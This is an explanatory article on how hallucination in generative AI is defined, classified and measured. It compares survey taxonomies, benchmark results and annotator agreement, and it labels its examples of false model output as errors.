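# How AI hallucination is defined, classified and measured

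## What is a hallucination in a generative AI system?

A hallucination is content that a generative AI system presents as fact, or as faithful to a source, but that the chosen standard of truth does not support. Generative systems produce text, images, sound or code on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, and most research on hallucination concerns these.

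*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests in which language models gave false answers about Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In one test, on 11 May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. In the other test, they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and none of the titles was correct. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. The real dissertation dates from 2001.

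Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of error, the plausible falsehood. One of their examples of a plain error is "How kan eye help?", which a reader can see is wrong without looking anything up. The false title for Kalai's dissertation is spelled correctly and plausible for a machine-learning thesis, so a reader would have to check a library catalogue or ask Kalai to find the error. In another example, from MIT course notes, someone asked the model Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for, and its suggestions included "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", a body that does not exist.

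### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on a corpus, a very large collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. The parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and DeepSeek-V3 has some 600 billion of them. After enough rounds, they encode spelling, grammar, the form of a birth notice or a court judgment, and many facts, particularly those that the corpus repeats.

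The model answers a prompt one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the probabilities are spread over many dates, each run may pick a different one, which is how one model can give three different birthdays in answer to the same question.

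Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that the pretraining text isn't labeled true or false. The model sees only positive examples of fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution from them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but is a poor assistant, so developers refine it in a second stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Some hallucinations remain, in large part because of how developers score their models.

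The finished model may have to answer from memory, using only what training stored in its parameters, with no document or search tool. All three dissertation titles were produced this way. Or the prompt may include a document, such as a contract to summarise or web pages that a search tool has fetched. Fetching text and adding it to the input is called retrieval. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the supplied text shifts the probabilities, usually toward better answers. It does not guarantee that the output will match the text. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the *Misinformation Review* of Harvard's Kennedy School, says that retrieval can improve the accuracy of chatbots that search the web, but that hallucinations persist because the models still generate language by predicting a likely next word.

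### Why fluency does not guarantee truth

Ignoring leap years, a sentence stating Kalai's birthday could name any of 365 dates. All 365 versions would be grammatical and in the same style, but 364 would be false. A model can learn the form of such a sentence from millions of other people's birthdays, but it can learn Kalai's birthday only from text that contains it.

Kalai and colleagues put this formally. They take a set $\mathcal{X}$ of plausible strings of text and divide it into valid strings $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. A base model is a probability distribution $\hat{p}$ over $\mathcal{X}$, and its error rate is the total probability that it places on the errors:

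$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E}) = \Pr_{x \sim \hat{p}}[x \in \mathcal{E}]$$

For hallucination, $\mathcal{E}$ becomes the set of plausible texts that contain at least one plausible falsehood. Fluency helps make a string plausible, and so helps place it in $\mathcal{X}$, but a fluent string can still lie in either $\mathcal{V}$ or $\mathcal{E}$. A model could stop producing garbled sentences and still assign as much probability as before to wrong birthdays.

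People tend to treat good prose as a sign of knowledge, since the two often go together in humans. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more readily the more conversational it was, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". The study concerns conversational manner more than grammar, but it also suggests that the qualities that make an answer pleasant to read can make readers less alert to its errors.

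### How the word widened

"Hallucination" was at first a positive term in computing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where researchers used it for adding convincing detail to an image, for instance when sharpening a low-resolution picture.

The use of "hallucination" to mean an error took hold in machine translation. Neural translation systems wrote far more fluent sentences than their statistical predecessors, but early comparisons noted that they tended to sacrifice accuracy for fluency. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which later papers usually cite under the name of co-author Katherine Lee, showed that in extreme cases these systems could produce translations "completely untethered from the source material", and called such translations hallucinations.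 The paper tested for them by making small changes to the input. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) explains that a system hallucinates under perturbation when a small change to the source sentence, such as a misspelling or a different capital letter, makes the translation far worse. Ji and colleagues give an example that arose without any such change, in which a German sentence saying that only more rigorous controls would detect some problem was translated into English text beginning "Blood alone moves the wheel of history".

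In translation, the word meant a rare and spectacular breakdown that anyone able to read both languages could spot. Research on summaries extended it to unsupported content, which is much more common and harder to see. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it, even a single word, lacked support in the document. One document was a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Two summarising systems produced fluent, on-topic sentences about it, but one said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and the other described Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour candidate, as a former mayor.

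Maynez and colleagues then had trained annotators mark the unsupported spans in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four systems and one by a BBC journalist, and three annotators judged each of the 2,500 summaries. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. By this standard, even a true statement can count as a hallucination. The journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never mentioned the year.

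The meaning of the word widened with chatbots, because people ask them questions without supplying a source text. When Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it described as confident statements that are not true. OpenAI's 2025 definition is similar: "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the same history and finds that much current work uses the word simply for fluent content that is factually wrong, judged against some notion of world knowledge that often goes unstated. Researchers now also apply the word to image descriptions that contradict the picture, and to actions by software agents that do not fit the agents' instructions or surroundings.

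The older senses of "hallucination" remained in use after newer ones appeared, so a translation researcher, a summarisation researcher and a chatbot developer may all report hallucinations but count different things.

### The standard definition and where it fits poorly

Later work most often quotes the definition by Ji and colleagues, who describe hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call this the most inclusive and standard formulation. They justify the term by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, because hallucinated text also seems to be based on something real. Several scientists reject the analogy because it suggests that software has a mind. The survey by Ji and colleagues also adopts the division of hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source,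 and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

The definition works well for the tasks the survey mostly covers. A summary is based on an article, a translation on a sentence in another language, and a match report on a table of scores. The tolerance for additions also varies with the task. Ji and colleagues note that researchers accept more invention in casual dialogue, where keeping the user engaged also matters, than in summaries.

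Read literally, the standard definition does not cover the dissertation title, which most people today would consider a clear hallucination. The user provided a question but no source content, so there was nothing to which the answer could be unfaithful. The answer was not nonsensical either.

The usual repair is to broaden the meaning of "source". Ji and colleagues do this for question answering, observing that the field had no standard definition yet and that its literature treats world knowledge as the source. Liu and colleagues see the same broadening in many later papers. It preserves the definition, but "provided" loses its meaning. Two graders can both read an article from beginning to end, whereas world knowledge has no clear boundary, changes over time, and is partly in dispute.

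### Reference, faithfulness, factuality, claim and abstention

The *reference* is whatever one checks an output against, which may be a supplied document, the training data, or the facts of the world. Liu and colleagues show that whether an output is correct can depend on which reference is used. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is wrong if the reference is the statement in the prompt, but right if the reference is the world.

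*Faithfulness* is agreement with the document, instructions or conversation the model was working from. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that the company TechCorp took in $2.1 billion in a quarter, when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. A summary saying that TechCorp exceeded expectations is unfaithful, which a reader can confirm from the article alone.

*Factuality* is agreement with established facts about the world. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, it makes a factual error, because Jon Fosse won. An output can be factual without being faithful, or faithful without being factual. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary was factual but unfaithful, while a summary that repeats a wrong date from a newspaper story is faithful but not factual.

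A *claim* is a single checkable statement within a longer output. The Murakami answer, as Liu and colleagues give it, also makes a second, true claim that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. Someone grading whole answers will mark this one as hallucinated, while someone counting claims will find one of two false.

*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Kalai and colleagues list "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as a valid output. The sentence conveys no fact about Zdan, but it asserts nothing false about him. DeepSeek-V3 was explicitly given the option to abstain when asked for Kalai's birthday, but it produced dates.

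### What "persistent" means

Researchers often call hallucination a persistent problem, meaning that the errors recur in each new generation of models, although their frequency changes, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI gives figures for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The share of wrong answers fell by almost two thirds because the newer model often abstained where the older one had guessed, even though it got slightly fewer questions right.

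Calling hallucinations persistent does not mean they are inevitable. OpenAI argues that language models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that never errs because it responds "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would be useless, so a low rate of false answers means little unless we also know how many questions the model answers correctly.

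In June 2026, Liu and colleagues still described hallucination as a problem in the most advanced models. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports November results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 26%, because the two tests ask different questions and use different denominators.

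## How do the surveys classify hallucinations?

Survey articles, which review the published research in a field, sort hallucinations largely by what the output conflicts with. For example, a wrong birthday conflicts with the facts of the world, while a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor conflicts with the news article it summarises. Most surveys use one of three schemes or a variation on one. The schemes share much of their vocabulary, but some of the shared words change meaning from one scheme to the next.

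### Intrinsic and extrinsic

The oldest scheme comes from the study of BBC summaries by Maynez and colleagues. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the model misrepresented material in the document, and extrinsic if the model added something the document does not contain. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic because Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but nothing there indicates that Khan is a former mayor. The "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith" is extrinsic because that name is not in the article.

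Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common than intrinsic ones. Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of the machine-written summaries contained at least one extrinsic hallucination, and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. For the journalists' own summaries, the figures were 73% and 7%.

Ji and colleagues kept the two terms but changed their definitions. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. For example, they classify two translations of a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is an extrinsic one. Later surveys mostly repeat these definitions.

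This slight change moves some errors from one category to the other. Maynez and colleagues asked where the material came from, whereas Ji and colleagues ask whether the source contradicts the claim. The BBC article neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Khan was once mayor, so under the newer definition the error becomes extrinsic. "Nigel Goldsmith" moves from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the candidate's first name in the article is Zac. Ji and colleagues' own summarisation example also changes category. Their source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and they label a summary that says 2021 as intrinsic. Under the older definition it is arguably extrinsic, because 2021 appears nowhere in the source. A reported share of intrinsic hallucinations therefore means little unless the study states which definition its annotators used.

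### Input-, context- and fact-conflicting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, propose three categories for large language models:

- An input-conflicting hallucination deviates from what the user provided. The input may have two parts, an instruction ("summarise this") and the material to work on.
- A context-conflicting hallucination conflicts with something the model itself generated earlier.
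- A fact-conflicting hallucination is inconsistent with established world knowledge, or cannot be verified by it.

In the survey's example of an input conflict, a user asks for a summary of a text about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas. In the example of a context conflict, a model describing the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, first names Adam Silver but later names his predecessor, Stern. In the example of a fact conflict, a model names Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal. The survey gives the correct answer as Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

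Unverifiable content is hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues note that many researchers would not call a plausible but uncheckable statement, such as an idea for a research paper, a hallucination. They count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting to have a clear standard, but concede that such content is not always harmful. This rule is workable, but the category's name does not quite fit, because a claim that nobody can check does not conflict with any known fact.

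The word "conflicting" also fits badly in another of Zhang and colleagues' cases. They gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned. They call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, although the answer adds to the input and does not contradict it. Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic.

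### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two main types. A factuality hallucination departs from verifiable facts about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or is inconsistent with itself.

Factuality hallucinations divide into contradictions and fabrications. A factual contradiction conflicts with real-world information. A model may name the wrong entity, such as Thomas Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell as the inventor of the telephone. It may also get the relation between entities wrong, for example by saying that Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved existing designs. A factual fabrication is a claim that no available source can verify. In the survey's example, a model says that the construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian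 tiger" to extinction. Huang and colleagues also count as fabrications overclaims such as the statement that the tower is widely recognised as having started the global green architecture movement.

The tiger is an odd example of an unverifiable claim, because no such animal ever existed and the claim is therefore false. It seems to differ from the telephone error in that it doesn't take the place of a correct fact. An annotator can correct the telephone error by replacing Edison's name with the real inventor's, but can only delete the tiger.

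Faithfulness hallucinations have three subtypes. Instruction inconsistency means the output does not do what the user asked. For example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies in English that the capital is Paris. Context inconsistency means the output is unfaithful to supplied text. A model summarizing a passage in which the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa writes that the river rises in mountain ranges. Logical inconsistency means the output contradicts itself, usually in a chain of reasoning. A model solving $2x + 3 = 11$ correctly reaches $2x = 8$ but then concludes that $x = 3$.

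"Context" is the word most likely to mislead readers comparing the surveys. Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own earlier output, while Huang and colleagues use it for the text the model was given. Zhang's context-conflicting hallucination therefore corresponds roughly to Huang's logical inconsistency, and Huang's context inconsistency corresponds to Zhang's input conflict.

Huang and colleagues also describe the older scheme, but they alter its definition of extrinsic hallucination. In their introduction, they define it as output that cannot be verified from the source. Their later definition adds "or external knowledge bases", so a true statement that is absent from the source but confirmed by an encyclopedia no longer counts as extrinsic.

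### One source text and six outputs

A single case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a user supplies the following text, adapted from the example by Ji and colleagues. (The FDA is the US drug regulator.)

> The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Before that, scientists had sequenced the virus's genome, identified possible vaccines and run successful clinical trials.

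The table applies the published definitions, as worded, to six outputs. In the fourth row, the prize is invented and the user supplies no text.

| Kind of error | Request and output | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Input-, context- or fact-conflicting | Factuality or faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the source | Summarise the text. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014." | Intrinsic | Two labels: input-conflicting, fact-conflicting | Two labels: context inconsistency, factual contradiction |
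| Unverifiable addition | Summarise the text. "One of the scientists privately doubted the vaccine." | Extrinsic | Two labels: input-conflicting, fact-conflicting | Two labels: context inconsistency, factual fabrication |
| True addition | Summarise the text. "The FDA approved Merck's Ebola vaccine in 2019." | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting, if additions count | Context inconsistency, if additions count |
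| Invented fact, no source | Which prize did the first Ebola vaccine win? "The 2020 Halvorsen Prize for Virology." | No label | Fact-conflicting | Factual fabrication |
| Ignored instruction | Translate the text into Spanish. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." | No label | Input-conflicting | Instruction inconsistency |
| Self-contradictory reasoning | Which came first, the trials or the approval? "The approval came after the trials, so the approval came first." | Intrinsic | Three labels: context-conflicting, input-conflicting, fact-conflicting | Three labels: logical inconsistency, context inconsistency, factual contradiction |

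No claim gets two labels under the intrinsic–extrinsic scheme, because a source cannot both contradict a claim and leave open whether it is true. But the scheme cannot classify the prize example unless world knowledge counts as the source, since there is no source text to compare it with. It also does not cover the untranslated sentence, which is true and supported by the text but is not in Spanish, as the user wanted. The self-contradictory answer gets a label only because its last clause also contradicts the supplied text.

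The two newer schemes cover all six outputs, but both give several labels to three of them. One reason is that the supplied text is true, so any output that contradicts it also contradicts real-world facts. If the text had wrongly given the year as 2018, a summary with the correct year would have been input-conflicting but not fact-conflicting. Because the definitions include no rule for choosing among the labels, two teams could agree on what is wrong with every output and still publish different shares for each type.

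The true addition is the hardest to classify. Merck does make the vaccine, so no factual label applies. Whether the output is unfaithful depends on whether an addition counts as a deviation, and the surveys' examples are clearer on this than their definitions. The Eihei-ji case suggests that Zhang and colleagues count additions as deviations. Huang and colleagues seem to as well, since they call it a context inconsistency when a model assumes that a nurse is a woman although the user's text doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Ji and colleagues say explicitly that an extrinsic hallucination can be correct and even helpful, but they note that most of the literature treats such additions with caution.

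Brunello (2026) notes in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that a factual contradiction resembles an intrinsic hallucination and a factual fabrication resembles an extrinsic one, except that the reference is the world instead of a supplied text. The schemes therefore combine two distinctions: which reference the output is judged against, and whether the output contradicts that reference or merely lacks its support. The older scheme classifies outputs only by their relation to one fixed reference, while Zhang and colleagues classify them mainly by which reference is involved. Huang and colleagues use both distinctions for facts, but they have only one category, context inconsistency, for both contradictions of a supplied text and additions to it.

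### Longer lists of types

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, separate contradictions from additions for supplied texts as well. They needed a finer scheme to train a hallucination detector, a model that reads another model's output, marks the hallucinated words, names the type of error and proposes a correction. Their scheme extends the one by Huang and colleagues to three levels, with eleven types at the lowest:

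- Under instructions, the output may perform the wrong task, or perform the right task but miss a requirement such as length or tone.
- Under supplied text, it may contradict the text, add baseless information or omit something that the task required.
- Under internal consistency, it may contradict itself or be structurally incoherent, for instance by repeating itself.
- Under contradiction of facts, it may recall a fact wrongly or draw a wrong inference from facts, such as mixing up two periods.
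- Under fabrication, it may invent an entity, or invent a claim or quotation about a real one.

Xu and colleagues also base some labels on the task. Baseless information counts as an error only when the task requires the model to stick to the given text. Mentioning Merck would be a hallucination in a summary but not in an essay about the vaccine, where the user wants new information.

The finer types are harder to tell apart. The team trained its main detector, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 90,000 examples, most of them containing errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o had inserted on request. On a test set of 2,248 outputs, half of them sound, the detector separated hallucinated outputs from sound ones with 89% accuracy and gave 83% the correct specific label. GPT-4o, given descriptions of the types and two examples, labeled 40% correctly. The detector did worst on errors of fact. For wrong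 inferences, its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of real cases it found, was 27 out of 100. It often labeled such errors as sound, and it also confused wrong inferences with wrong recall. When the team added relevant Wikipedia passages to the input, the score rose to 52 for wrong inferences and from 81 to 98 for invented entities. Many of the failures therefore came from missing knowledge, not unclear definitions.

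*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists fourteen types, but they overlap heavily. The list begins with two complete schemes, intrinsic/extrinsic and factuality/faithfulness, and then adds its own types. The same hypothetical summary, which says the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine that it approved in the source, illustrates both intrinsic and faithfulness hallucination. The answer that drifts from Silver to Stern, which Zhang and colleagues used as an example of context conflict, is classified here as a "nonsensical" response. The example of temporal disorientation is the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, but he has never won it, so changing the year would not make the claim true.

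The list also uses different criteria for different categories. "Ethical" hallucinations are defined by the harm they do, such as falsely accusing a professor, while "code generation" hallucinations are defined by the task. Cossio also gives two definitions of extrinsic hallucinations: text that the input neither supports nor refutes, and text inconsistent with the training data. A sentence copied exactly from the training data could meet the first definition but not the second if the user's document neither supports nor refutes it.

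In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) return to a short list of types and try to define them exactly. For each query $q$ they assume a set $F(q)$ of acceptable responses, and they call any response outside that set a hallucination. Their three main types are factual hallucinations, which assert something untrue; faithfulness hallucinations, which fail to satisfy an instruction in the query; and logical inconsistencies, which contain claims that contradict each other. A response can belong to more than one type. In their example, a user asks about Joe Biden's achievements as president. The response says that he took office in 2020, introduces an account of his record, and then credits him with raising tariffs on China during Trump's term. Li and colleagues give this response all three labels and acknowledge that the boundaries "are not always distinct".

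They also add a type that the other schemes lack. A "procedural" hallucination is a response in which every statement is true but the model had no proper basis for any of them. If $D$ is the set of true statements about the world, $X$ the training data and $r$ the response, the condition is

$$\text{statements}(r) \subseteq D \quad\text{and}\quad x \not\models s \ \text{ for every } s \in \text{statements}(r) \text{ and every } x \in X$$

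where $x \not\models s$ means that the training item $x$ does not support the statement $s$. The idea is that a lucky guess is not knowledge, and a model that guesses correctly today may guess wrongly tomorrow. As written, though, the condition looks at each training item separately. A model that correctly combined two documents to reach a conclusion that neither supports alone would be hallucinating. Outsiders also could rarely apply the test, because they would have to search the training data.

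### Type, cause, task and stage of development

All the categories so far, apart from some of Cossio's and the procedural type, describe a visible feature of the output. Surveys also sort hallucinations by cause, so the same sentence can be classified in two ways. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb" is a relation error by type and an "imitative falsehood" by cause, meaning a misconception that the model learned because the training data repeats it. A grader with a reliable reference can determine the type but usually has to infer the cause. For example, the summary with the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine would look the same whether the error came from a bad document in the training data, inattention to the supplied text or an unlucky random choice of token.

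Brunello contrasts Huang's types with a 2023 scheme by Wang and colleagues that sorts hallucinations by the component at fault. The fault may lie in the model, which can lack knowledge or reason badly; in the retrieval step, which can supply distracting or misleading text; or in word-by-word generation, where one bad choice can cause errors in the rest of the answer. This division is often more useful to engineers, because replacing a search tool is a very different job from retraining a model.

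Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sort the causes of hallucination by six stages of development: data collection and preparation, model architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, and inference (when the model produces answers). They separately describe how hallucination appears in particular tasks. A translation may be grammatical but change the meaning of the original. In summarization, paraphrasing gives the model more chances to introduce errors than copying sentences from the source.

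Alansari and Luqman repeat the two older schemes, but some of their examples no longer match the definitions. They define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts a source document, but illustrate it with a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. That contradicts the known correct answer, so Huang and colleagues would call it a factual contradiction. Their example of a logical inconsistency is a model that gives 50 as the result of 5 + 5 × 5. The correct result is 30, but a single wrong number cannot contradict itself.

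*Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), uses "lifecycle" to mean both the stages of a model (data, training and inference) and the ways of handling a hallucination (cause, detection, mitigation and prevention). It places ten causes along the stages, then combines the two lists into a grid of twelve cells and assigns research methods to them. For example, correcting a finished answer counts as mitigation, and cleaning the training data counts as prevention. Developers can use the grid to see what kind of remedy exists at a given stage, but it doesn't help graders decide what is wrong with an output.

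The eight surveys compare as follows.

| Survey | How it sorts outputs | How it groups causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic, extrinsic; further definitions for each task | Data; training and inference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-, context- and fact-conflicting | Stages from pretraining to inference |
| Huang and colleagues | Factuality and faithfulness, with five subtypes | Data, training, inference |
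| Alansari and Luqman | Repeats the schemes of Ji and of Huang | Six stages of development |
| Cossio | Fourteen overlapping types | Data, model, prompt |
| Li and colleagues | Factual, faithfulness, logical; also procedural | Mathematical origins, empirical causes |
| Brunello | Reviews the schemes of Ji and of Huang | Training data; training and inference; architecture |
| Lamba and colleagues | No separate scheme for outputs | Ten causes under data, training and inference |

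### Errors on the edge of the category

The surveys also disagree about which failures are hallucinations, such as answers that are true but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as a separate problem. In their example, a model says there are four steps for replacing a flat tyre and gives only the first two. Li and colleagues classify incomplete answers as faithfulness hallucinations. If a user asks when Biden took office and whom he defeated, a model that correctly gives only the date has hallucinated, though less severely than one that answers neither part. Xu and colleagues also include omission among their eleven types of hallucination. A test built on Li's or Xu's scheme would count some entirely truthful answers as hallucinations.

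The surveys also disagree about whether bias counts as hallucination. Zhang and colleagues again keep the two separate, and classify a model's description of a typical elementary school teacher as a woman as bias. Huang and colleagues accept the distinction but, as with the nurse, count some biased assumptions as hallucinations. Lamba and colleagues go further and list culturally skewed output as a form of hallucination. One of their examples is a model that responds to Arabic prompts with Western foods such as ravioli. Such a reply may serve the user poorly, but it need not assert anything false.

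The surveys agree more about fiction. Alansari and Luqman distinguish creativity, which is deliberate, from hallucination, which neither the designer nor the user intended. Xu and colleagues exclude artistic invention from fabrication. Whether an output is a hallucination therefore depends partly on what the user requested, so the Parisian tiger would be acceptable in a children's story.

### Can annotators apply the categories consistently?

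A classification is useful for measurement only if different people put the same output in the same category. The best evidence comes from the original study by Maynez and colleagues, in which three annotators labelled each word of a summary as faithful, intrinsically hallucinated or extrinsically hallucinated. The team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, depending on which person or system wrote the summaries. Researchers conventionally call this substantial agreement. Kappa was higher, from 0.88 to 0.91, when annotators judged whether hallucinated summaries were nevertheless true.

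Those figures are good, but the conditions were favourable, since the summaries were one sentence long and the annotators had trained for the task in two pilot studies. The figure for the three labels also combines two decisions, whether a word is hallucinated and, if so, which kind it is, so it does not separately measure how well people can tell intrinsic from extrinsic errors.

Xu and colleagues ran a narrower test. Two of them acted as annotators, reading outputs in which GPT-4o had planted an error of a specified type and judging whether the error fitted that type's definition and met some further criteria. They agreed on 81% of the items. This percentage isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with the kappa values. Checking a proposed label is also easier than choosing one from eleven. Only 66% of the 1,240 planted errors passed, even though GPT-4o had worked from the definitions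 and examples and an automatic filter had already removed many failures.

None of the eight surveys lists a comparable test of its categories among its contributions. Lamba and colleagues write that researchers who apply their rules to the same studies should reach "broadly consistent classifications", but they report no agreement figure when describing their methods, and they acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. A more basic obstacle, according to Brunello, is that the field has no quantitative definition of hallucination, meaning an objective, measurable criterion for deciding whether an output is one.

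None of the eight surveys sets out to combine error rates from many studies into one estimate, as medical reviews often do with trial results. Cossio quotes figures of 19% for logical inconsistencies, 12% for temporal errors and 6% for ethical violations, all from other publications. These are shares of hallucinations that had already been identified, so they don't measure how often a model hallucinates.

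Lamba and colleagues come closest to the procedure of a medical review. They started with 157 articles published between 2020 and 2025, removed 58 because they could not obtain the full text, and kept 30 after further screening. For each article, they recorded the stage it addressed, the kind of intervention or analysis, the evaluation criterion and the strength of the evidence, but they do not list a hallucination rate.

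## Must a hallucination be false, and false by what standard?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The chatbot, whose training data ends in September 2023, answers that Tokyo held them from 23 July to 8 August 2021. This is wrong, because Paris held the Games in 2024. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that the answer is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data. Researchers who judge answers against real-world facts would count it as one. Some researchers also count certain true answers as hallucinations.

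### The training data as the standard

HalluLens is a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, three of whom also worked on the survey by Ji and colleagues. It keeps the survey's two terms but defines each against a fixed source. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. HalluLens treats factuality as separate from hallucination.

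Two more answers about the Olympics show how the three differ. If a model says that Cape Town held the latest Games, it produces an extrinsic hallucination, since Cape Town has never hosted them. If a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination.

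Bang and colleagues give two reasons for separating hallucination from factuality. First, factuality has to be judged against something outside the model, and people sometimes dispute the facts. Hallucination, in their sense, depends only on whether an output agrees with the model's own sources. Second, the two problems have different remedies. A model that abstains when its training data contains no answer will stop inventing bookstores, but it won't gain any new information about the world. Abstention wouldn't prevent the Tokyo answer either, because the training data supports it. Correcting that error requires newer information, for instance through retrieval.

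The drawback of this standard is that it excludes errors the model learned from its training data. By this standard, a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, however controversial the claim is. A model that repeats the common misconception that Edison invented the light bulb is therefore not hallucinating.

"Consistent with the training data" is also hard to define. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, points out that if the training data counts as a model's input, this input tends to contradict itself. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so every output would pass the test of following from the data. He notes that the definition would need a different logic, which would complicate the idea of an output "following from" its input. Bang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only whether some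 part of the data supports the claim, but then two contradictory answers can both pass if different web pages support them.

### The facts of the world as the standard

*HalluLens* criticises Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for merging hallucination with factuality, since both groups judge the answers models give from memory against facts about the world. This standard is still in use, for example in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

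The main argument for this standard is that it fits what users want to know. If someone books a trip based on an outdated answer, it doesn't help them that the training data supported it. Van Deemter also gives a more technical reason. When a system turns a database record into a sentence, a grader can check whether the sentence follows from the record. If the record describes a cheap Italian restaurant and the sentence calls it vegetarian, the sentence fails, even if the restaurant really is vegetarian. With an open question or an essay topic, it is hard to say what input the text should express, so the grader has to ask whether the text is true.

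He doubts that graders can always answer that question objectively, and cites a political essay as an example. Checking claims against facts about the world therefore works best on questions with settled answers, such as who won a prize or when a vaccine was approved.

### When a true answer counts as a hallucination

Li and colleagues apply both standards. They count untrue statements as hallucinations, but also true statements that lack support in the training data, which they call "procedural" hallucinations.

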